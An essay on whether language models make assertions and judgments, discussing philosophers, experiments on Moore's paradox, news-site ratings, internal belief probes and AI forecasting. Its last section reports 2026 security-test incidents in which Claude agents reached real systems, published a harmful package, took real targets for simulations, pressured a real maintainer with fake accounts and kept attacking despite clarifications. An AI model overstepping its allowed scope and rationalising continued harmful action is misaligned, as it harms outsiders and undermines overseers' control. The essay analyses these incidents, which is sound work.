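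One objection is that a model trained only on text can't look at a bracelet and report its colour. The parrot has the opposite limitation, since it can report but can't reason. Brandom argues that no language could consist only of reports, but he allows that people use some concepts only in reasoning. It doesn't follow that a speaker could use all of its concepts this way. The objection is weaker for models that take in images. A person blind from birth can also reason about red without being able to recognize it.

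Simonelli's argument therefore deals fairly well with the half of Brandom's account about which claims follow from which. The other half is about responsibility. An LLM might know exactly what a person commits to by saying "the patient is allergic" without being committed to anything when it produces those words.

### Why LLMs might not assert anything

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that LLMs can't perform speech acts, at least for now. Using language is usually a way of acting, and acting requires intentions. In his Kantian view, only a being that organizes and maintains itself, as a living thing does, can have intentions of its own, whereas a mechanism gets its purposes from outside. He added "for now" because he thought LLMs had taken a first step towards organizing themselves. His argument depends on his view of what can have intentions, and someone who judges by conduct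 will reject that view, since AI agents already behave as if they had intentions, even if people give them their goals.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) bases its case on the sampling rule that picks each token of an LLM's text. The simplest rule always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random from a fixed number of likely tokens, or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some threshold. Under these random rules, the same question can get different answers, which may look like choosing. Keshet replies that randomness makes an outcome unpredictable but does not make it anyone's own. He is surely right, because a nurse who rolled dice to decide whether to give an injection would exercise no more judgment than one who always followed the chart.

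The random draw is only the last step. If a model given the chart assigns "allergic" a probability of 99.9 percent, the draw hardly matters, and under the simplest rule for choosing tokens there is no draw. Whether the model took account of reasons depends on how it arrived at the probabilities. Keshet says this too is only producing tokens according to learned statistical patterns, even when the model writes out several lines of reasoning and compares them. That is close to the redescription fallacy, which is inferring what a model cannot do from how it produces text. He also says training does not involve sampling. This is true of the first stage, but in later training the model often learns from answers it has generated.

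Keshet argues more broadly that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, his term for original intentionality, and be able to treat its actions as its own. He contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. He says a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. He puts LLMs in the same category as the thermometer because they have no single point of view from which to endorse or disown what they produce.

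There are two problems with using this argument to show that LLMs don't assert. First, a six-year-old who says that the dog ate the ham has asserted it, although we would hardly hold the child morally responsible as we would an adult. So a system might be able to assert without being a proper target of blame. Second, Keshet says that commitment requires intentionality, while Brandom tries to explain intentionality through commitments and the reasons people give for them. So a follower of Brandom can't accept the claim that LLMs lack intentionality as an independent reason to think that they lack commitments.

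Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true, that it is appropriate to say it, and that they are sincere. These claims rest, respectively, on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to other people and to their own inner life. Monti thinks chatbots have none of these relations, so he calls them linguistic machines, which perform with language but don't make such claims the way speakers do. The first relation is the easiest to imagine a machine having, since an agent on a ward could check a bracelet with a camera. Sincerity is harder, because it is unclear what a chatbot's words would have to match.

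### Consequences and who bears them

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts that LLMs take part in communication, since people read their outputs and act on them, but he argues that only the people keep score. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and without them the output has no standing. To undertake a commitment, one must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences when others withdraw one's entitlements. He says this is a position in a social practice, so no test of behaviour can show that a system has it. Adding a camera or improving the model would not satisfy him either.

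Fenoglio is right that ability and standing are different. Someone who knows the law as well as any judge still can't sentence anybody. But if that person became a judge, their standing would change without any change in their ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position he describes. If they could, what today's LLMs lack depends partly on how we treat them, and it would be odd if an institution could turn a system that didn't judge into one that did just by changing its own rules.

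In Brandom's essay, a speaker can face consequences without suffering. A speaker who can't justify a claim loses the authority the claim would otherwise have had, so other people can no longer rely on it while leaving the speaker to answer objections. An AI agent could lose authority like this if, for example, the staff on a ward stopped accepting its word about allergies after a run of errors. They would stop relying on a bad thermometer too. The agent differs from the thermometer only if it can answer a challenge with reasons, withdraw the claim if the reasons fail, and take account of the withdrawal afterwards.

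Within one conversation, an LLM can withdraw a claim and stop relying on it, but the same model may go on making that claim in its other conversations. A person who kept withdrawing a statement to one colleague and repeating it to the next would soon lose credibility, but it isn't clear that an LLM is a single speaker across all its conversations.

### Whose commitment is it?

People who rely on a company's chatbot can sometimes hold the company responsible for what the chatbot said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected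 this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

The decision is evidence that somebody was committed to the chatbot's answer, but not that the chatbot itself was, so it doesn't refute those who say that nothing a chatbot produces is an assertion. Moffatt was entitled to rely on the answer, and someone had to compensate him when it proved false, so both the licence and the responsibility that come with an assertion were present. But the responsibility was Air Canada's. The tribunal saw no difference between the chatbot and any other part of the airline's website, and an ordinary web page can bind a company without itself asserting anything.

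The payment doesn't show that the chatbot *wasn't* committed, either. If a clerk at the airport had given Moffatt the same wrong advice, the airline would probably have had to pay too, but we would still say that the clerk had made the claim. We would also expect the clerk to be able to explain it, perhaps by admitting they had misread the policy. So one party can pay for a mistake while another answers for it. Keshet and Fenoglio both leave responsibility with the people and institutions that build and use LLMs, which seems right for compensation whichever theory of assertion is correct.

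The simplest theory that fits the case is that chatbots speak for the companies that run them, as a press officer does. This works for ticket prices, where the company has a policy and the chatbot's job is to state it. It works less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the causes of the First World War. The company has no view on this, and it commonly warns users that the chatbot can make mistakes, which withdraws part of the licence that an assertion would give. If you run a downloaded model on your own computer, there may be no company for it to speak for. You could take responsibility for its answer by repeating it to somebody else, but then you are the one asserting it.

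The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take seriously both the reasons to say that chatbots assert things and the reasons to deny it, and they think we need a category in between. They reject the ideas that chatbots merely speak for others and that users are playing make-believe. They compare chatbots to young children, who make something like assertions before they can do everything that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne call these proto-assertions. When a toddler points and says "dog", parents already correct a mistake and ask questions, although they don't expect much of a defence.

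Comparing chatbots with toddlers shows that a speaker can have some parts of assertion without others, which people tend to miss when they argue over a yes-or-no answer. The comparison is less helpful for deciding how to treat chatbots. A toddler can't give reasons but has a single life in which to learn how, whereas a chatbot can produce many reasons but has separate conversations that don't add up to such a life.

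### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

A system that makes assertions should have some grasp of what assertion requires of a speaker. The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, because people forget things, so the absurdity comes from asserting them. In Brandom's terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment with the first half and disowns it with the second. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is merely reading the first half aloud from a piece of paper, without asserting it.

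For *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used this paradox to test 12 LLMs. Eleven were publicly downloadable models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers gave each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They told the models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. When the models could reason before answering, they accepted Moore's sentence less, though K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time.

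The models might have memorized that sentences of this form are bad. To check, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half or put other material in the middle, and found that this generally didn't make the sentence more acceptable. They then kept the words the same and changed the situation. In the new situation, a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed", and adds that she doesn't believe it.

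| What Robin says | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| The ordinary sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

The last row shows that even in the classroom, the models' acceptance of a sentence of Moore's kind depended on whether Robin was reading the claim or making it.

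So the models gave mostly sensible answers. The rest of the study was about whether they got there by thinking about the speaker. In the theory of communication that Zheng and colleagues used, a listener who hears a remark u works out how likely it is that the speaker is in some situation s by the rule

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was to begin with, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation would be to say u. If the speaker would never say u in that situation, S(u | s) is zero, so the product is zero and the listener should rule the situation out, however common it is.

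Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believed, and whether she was asserting, reading, teasing or misspeaking. Each model rated how likely Robin was to make various remarks in each situation, which shows what kind of speaker it predicts. In separate prompts, the researchers gave the model a remark and had it rate how likely each situation was, which shows how it behaves as a listener.

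In the role of speaker, most of the models followed the norm that one should assert only what one believes. Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but a feeling of dread makes her believe that it isn't. In these models' answers, she would say that the walkway isn't safe, and would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that". Brandom would find it odd for her to say that the walkway isn't safe, because she couldn't defend the claim if anyone asked.

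The same models did not apply this rule as listeners. Given the sentence "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that", they answered that it might well come from someone in exactly that situation. With reasoning switched on, they accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2 and 34 percent, so reasoning made the mismatch worse. Only one of the 12 models gave matching answers as speaker and listener in every situation when it reasoned.

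Without context, the models rejected the sentence in 70 percent of their written lines of reasoning by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and they often named Moore. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they usually found another reading of it. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time it considered the walkway, and in about half of these cases it rejected the sentence for that reason, even though the context made sense of what Robin said. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

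That conclusion fits the results, but it may not extend to the most capable systems. The downloadable models had at most 36 billion parameters, and Zheng and colleagues accept that larger commercial models may differ. They tested only one form of the paradox, using English sentences built from templates. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They gave the speaker and listener tasks only to models. People who hear a strange remark also look for the least strange explanation, and may consider situations in which they would have expected the speaker to say something else. Without the same ratings from people, we can't tell how much of the mismatch is peculiar to machines.

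The study also tests what the model thinks Robin may say, not what the model itself is doing when it speaks. Many people who make assertions every day couldn't explain Moore's paradox, and a model could explain it perfectly without asserting anything. Seeing how an agent keeps track of its own claims would be more revealing. Suppose the agent on the ward has reported an allergy and then finds that the bracelet belonged to someone else. Correcting its own log would be a start, but a good nurse would also ring the pharmacist, who is still withholding the amoxicillin because of the report.

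## What do experiments show about how AI systems reach their verdicts?

In the Moore's paradox study, models often reached a sensible answer by citing a rule about sentences, without working out what the speaker believed. So a system can reach the right verdict in a way we would hesitate to call judging. Some researchers think LLMs work like this in general, and their best-known evidence comes from an experiment on news websites.

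### Rating the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six now-old LLMs (five released in 2024 and one in 2025) whether news websites were reliable. Each model received the text of 2,286 English-language homepages, one at a time. It had to call each site reliable or unreliable, identify its political leaning, and list keywords that explained its verdict. The prompt did not define "reliable". Loru and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on standards such as accuracy, correcting errors and saying who owns them.

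The models caught 85 to 97 percent of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well on the reliable ones, and the two harshest models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, wrongly rejected 32 and 35 percent of them. Loru and colleagues also used a second rating service, which covered 916 of the sites. The models' agreement with it was often above 90 percent for the best and worst sites, but they differed over those in the middle. GPT-4o mini called three-quarters of the middling sites unreliable.

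Loru and colleagues then looked for signs of how the models had reached these verdicts. When a model rated a site unreliable, the homepage words it picked as decisive were often political, such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable sites, two of the models often picked "local news". But the keywords that summarized a site's content were similar for reliable and unreliable sites, so the models seem to have responded more to how a site presented its topics than to the topics themselves.

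Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models also misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than the rest. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme political language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may treat extreme language as a sign of misinformation. They don't think the models favour a party.

Given only a site's address and not its homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. With the full homepage, it scored 0.86. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it, so reading the page hardly helped it.

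Loru and colleagues infer from these results that the models may rely on associations between words and on prior expectations about a site instead of weighing evidence against a standard. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when something sounds plausible and nobody verifies it.

The evidence suggests that models rely on word associations, but it doesn't show that particular words caused the verdicts. A model gives its keywords as part of its answer, so it could list "deep state" after rejecting a site for some other reason. The political pattern is better evidence because it appears in the verdicts themselves. But the comparison used only two grades, so the right-leaning sites may have been closer to NewsGuard's borderline. As for the addresses, most people who know the BBC could say whether it is reliable without looking at its homepage. They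 would rely on its reputation, which is often a good reason to trust or distrust a source.

### Fifty people and a team of agents

Loru and colleagues also gave a similar task to 50 people with no training in checking sources. Each person chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them. They then looked at six Italian sites, reading up to two articles on each, and decided whether each site was reliable. A team of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. One agent chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five scored the site on one criterion each, and the last gave a verdict.

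On the 27 sites that both the people and the agents could rate, the people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also many that it considers reliable. They rejected 77 percent of the sites that the people had called reliable. Loru and colleagues cite a recent analysis of 67 studies, which found that people also tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news.

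Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave weight to who owned the site, as professional fact-checkers do, while people gave more weight to emotional language and good writing. So the people seem to have relied on surface features of the text at least as much as the agents did.

Loru and colleagues nevertheless think that people ranked accuracy first because they understood and thought about the content, while the agents did so because of word patterns learned in training. That may be true, but nothing in the experiment shows that the two groups made the same choice for different reasons.

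### Are there only word patterns?

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of Loru's co-authors, draws a much stronger conclusion. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he writes that an LLM "cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world". He says that people in the news experiment considered facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. But according to the published methods, the people gave scores and a yes-or-no answer, which don't reveal what they were thinking about.

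*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes an LLM's writing as a random walk on a network of tokens, where the paths between tokens carry probabilities learned from text. The rule for drawing the next token doesn't test for truth, so the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. On this view, a conclusion is just where the walk stops, and it is true when the probabilities happen to match the facts.

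This argument takes the probabilities as given, but the dispute is about how a model arrives at them. In Othello-GPT, they depended on an internal record of the board. One could also describe a nurse dictating a note as a walk on a network, since each word she says makes some next words more likely than others. That description would be accurate, but it would leave out the patient she is looking at. Inferring from it that she had no beliefs about the patient would be a version of the redescription fallacy.

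Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare seven stages of human judgment with what they take to be the corresponding stages in an LLM, and find a gap at each. Some of these gaps are real. For example, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" can tell from the voice that it is a threat, whereas a model with only a transcript has to infer this from the words. But a person reading the transcript would have to do the same, and would still have beliefs about whether it was a threat.

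### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Whether an LLM has anything like beliefs depends partly on its internal states, which researchers can examine. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined those of two downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were testing one item on a list of possible signs of consciousness, though they don't claim that the models are conscious. The item requires a system to form beliefs, act on them, and update them by monitoring itself.

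They use "belief" to mean an internal representation of a possible answer that guides what the model does next. They set two such beliefs against each other by adding a false claim to a factual question that the model could normally answer. For instance, they told the model that, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it. The correct answer is Nissan. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

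The researchers copied the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, at many points as it reasoned. They inserted each state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then started to write about Nissan, they counted Nissan as present in that state. An answer's dominance is the share of tested states in which it was present, excluding positions in the text where neither answer was found. The table gives the right answer's dominance minus the wrong answer's, so a negative number means the wrong answer was more dominant.

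| What the researchers added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
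| The wrong answer, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of the wrong answer had far less effect on the models than a claim that it was true, which suggests they weren't responding only to which words were in the prompt. The models also gave more weight to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post, as a sensible person would, although Gemma was very easy to persuade with either source.

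Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then intervened to see whether these states affected the answer. They took a state that carried the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the model's internal states as it reasoned. This made that answer more likely relative to the other one in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers counted any shift toward that answer as a success, even if the model would still have given its original answer.

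To test self-monitoring, researchers showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a particular answer had been in its own internal states, without explaining what the labels meant. The model then had to label new questions. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Gemma was right 39 to 48 percent of the time. Llama was right 46 to 54 percent of the time on factual questions, but hardly better than chance on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. When the researchers inserted the wrong answer into Gemma's internal states without changing the text of the factual questions, Gemma reported high dominance for that answer on 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent. Its reports therefore depended partly on its internal states.

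These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have nothing resembling beliefs, since the models had internal states that responded to evidence and helped determine what they said. But these are beliefs only in a minimal sense, because the states represent "Fiat" or "Nissan" rather than the claim that Fiat made the car. One could reply that the question supplies the rest, as it does when a nurse answers by nodding. A more serious problem is that the instruction to trust the user favoured the wrong answer most. A person following that instruction might say "Fiat" without believing it. The measure doesn't clearly distinguish taking an answer to be true from getting ready to give it, and Frege's account of judgment depends on that distinction.

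The evidence for self-monitoring is also incomplete. A nurse who notices that she is unsure about a dose looks it up. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed that a model can report something about its own states, but they say it is still unclear how the model uses this monitoring to revise those states.

### Telling belief from fact

A system may have beliefs without understanding what a belief is. Suppose a patient says, "I believe I'm allergic to penicillin", but tests have shown that he isn't. His belief is false, but he does hold it, and a nurse who wants to reassure him has to keep both facts in mind. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether LLMs can make this kind of distinction. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* reports that they found the models systematically failed to distinguish belief from knowledge and fact,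 particularly in the first person.

Davidson would have taken this seriously, because he thought that nothing can have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be false. But the models' trouble with the first person suggests a more ordinary explanation. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, so a model that reads "I believe I'm allergic" may correct the medical claim when the question was about what the patient believes. The finding also covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

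### Verdicts that events can check

NewsGuard's ratings are people's opinions, and they may appear in a model's training text. Forecasting avoids both problems. If a question is about next month's election, the answer isn't in any model's training data, and the result doesn't depend on what raters find plausible.

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has been comparing a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A bot is usually a leading LLM inside a program that guides its research with search tools and a series of prompts. In the table, a score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

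| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, for questions from May to August 2026, is a statistical tie between the bots and the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 percent of the time. A tie like this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus calculated that the spring results were compatible with the bots being almost 5 points behind or more than 2 points ahead. The best individual people also still lead, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

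In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. This is weaker evidence than the team comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote before the contest ended that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier he had argued that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

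The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 on a separate test against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It cites a question about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, on which the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts in response to prominent news and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that takes its numbers from the markets can't show this restraint, because its forecasts will move whenever the markets do.

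If an AI forecasting bot only copied a betting market, the credit for its accuracy would belong to the bettors. Some bots may have this flaw, and researchers could test for it by hiding market prices from them. Many people would also follow the market, and we would still say they had made a judgment, though one that relied on other people's.

De Neufville suggests that machines succeed differently from people. By judgment he means the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, and he thinks machines are generally worse at it than we are. But he has come to believe that human forecasters often use this sense in place of analysis that would take too long, and an AI can do that analysis. For a question about Ethiopia, his company's agent read official election results in Amharic, and he says that an LLM can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

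If he is right, people are the ones taking the shortcut. But he uses "judgment" to mean a particular way of reaching an answer, and a forecast is a theoretical judgment however one reaches it, as long as somebody takes it to be right. A chemist who weighs a sample judges its weight just as much as one who guesses it by holding the sample.

The forecasts also count against the idea that LLMs only produce what sounds plausible. Forecasts lose points when they are wrong, so a system that often made forecasts that merely sounded right would not tie with professionals over a whole season. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the bots are accurate because their search tools ground the text in outside facts. That is surely part of the reason, but professional forecasters would also do badly if they couldn't read the news.

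### Easy questions, asked again

A system that forecasts well may still fail at much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows some coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested whether each of 18 models could answer correctly every time, across repeated attempts and across the variants.

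The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently. Each could answer every kind of question at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't apply it reliably. For the weakest model, the gap between its best and its consistent performance was 80 percentage points.

The best models' scores fall partly because getting four questions in a row right is harder than getting one right. Anyone who is right 97 percent of the time, with mistakes that occur at random, will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also started from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak points. And although most people can count mugs, they might not count them correctly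 every time.

Still, inconsistent answers reveal a problem that a single right answer would hide. If a nurse reads one label correctly but misreads another that differs only in layout, something irrelevant is affecting what she sees. The same must be true of a model that answers a question correctly and then fails on a close variant. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were to questions about images, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. This makes sense if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. Someone who sees three mugs where there are four will give the wrong number even if they reason perfectly. Many of these failures are therefore failures of perception more than of judgment, though they would matter just as much to a patient whose bracelet an agent had misread.

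### When does a shortcut matter?

People can also reach their verdicts by odd routes, and they don't always know what those routes are. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and never mentioned its position. They seem to have judged badly rather than not judged at all, which suggests that a bad route and a false explanation aren't enough to rule out judgment.

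So a model's reliance on a shortcut is evidence about how well it judges, and especially about where it will fail, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. A model that treats angry political language as a sign of lies will do well as long as the two go together, but it will misjudge an honest paper with a fierce editorial page. Researchers can't learn this from the model's score on ordinary sites, where the shortcut works.

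Whether a shortcut is harmless depends on what happens when it stops working. An experienced nurse may usually rely on the colour of a bracelet, but if she learns that the hospital has changed its colours, she reads the print. To find out whether a model can do the same, researchers have to separate the cue from what it normally indicates. They could do this with Loru and colleagues' websites by putting the text of a careful local newspaper under the address of a notorious conspiracy site, and vice versa. A model that went by reputation would get both wrong, while one that read the pages should notice that something was off. It would also be worth showing the same pages to people, since the fifty volunteers in Rome might easily have been fooled too.

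## What happens when an AI system is wrong about what is real?

Student nurses often practise on mannequins. Suppose a hospital tells a student nurse that she will be working on a simulated ward, then sends her to a real one by mistake. Her patient sweats, has a pulse and asks for water, and she thinks the mannequin is realistic. If she takes every sign of life as proof of a good simulation, nothing the patient does can show her that she is wrong.

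In 2026, several AI agents made similar mistakes during security tests. The incidents bear on what Smith called deference, which means giving the world precedence over one's representation of it. Some of these agents had false information about their situation and plenty of chances to discover that it was false.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems. Each model's task was to find a piece of secret information in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. But a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

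In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a real public site. It had noticed that the site's defences looked "like the REAL internet", but one step later it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic then showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real at about 1 percent of its steps. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies lacked the background that made a simulation plausible, and a good simulation would also produce realistic results. But it's much easier to fake a few websites than the whole internet,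 so as the results accumulated, the model should have increasingly doubted that it was in a simulation.

An unreleased research model did better at first by testing whether the internet it had reached was real, but it concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. This may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.

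Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It correctly recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command to give up didn't work. It eventually entered an outsider's system, which it also took to be part of the exercise.

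For the first three cases, Anthropic replayed parts of the record with changes, to see what would make the model stop.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Said more often that it might be real, but acted about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the system was on the live public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
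| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Continued in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Continued in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
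| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm message from the operator prohibiting access | Continued in 0% of runs |

Opus 4.7 acted differently depending on whether it had permission, which makes sense because it already thought the company was real. The Mythos 5 result is more puzzling because the added signs changed the model's statements but not its actions.

### Mistaken or misaligned?

If Claude honestly believed that nobody could be hurt, its behaviour might be called an accident. Anthropic took roughly that view in July, when it described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended, and identified two faults: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever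 conclusion let the model continue, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence of bias comes partly from the timing of Mythos 5's change of mind. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure later fell almost to zero, although the model was still dealing with real systems, and then rose to about 30 percent near the end.

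Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing when it had just admitted some chance of real harm. In 56 percent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 percent when challenged.

Even a 5 percent chance that it was acting in the real world should have been enough to make Mythos 5 stop and check. A nurse who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the mannequin is a patient shouldn't practise a dangerous injection on it. So Mythos 5 made a poor theoretical judgment about where it was, if it judged at all, and a poor practical judgment about what to do given its doubts.

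Anthropic also examined the model's internal states, using a tool that translates them into written descriptions. At 19 percent of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. Its researchers disagreed about some underlying questions, including "What does it mean for a model to hold a belief?"

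None of the models seems to have had a goal beyond its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Both findings matter for judging how dangerous the models are, but they don't make the models' reasoning any better.

### Telling the model that its target is a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

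In August, AISI's researchers weren't yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They investigated by replaying the worst run with different information, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a model's history gets too long, the model writes a summary of its own work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed wording that described real people as characters, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the maintainer was outside the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and even that the attack would not lead to the secret information.

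The researchers started the model from each version of the summary and either let it carry on working or asked it about the situation. Another program simulated the results of its actions, so nobody was at risk. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on working, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications.

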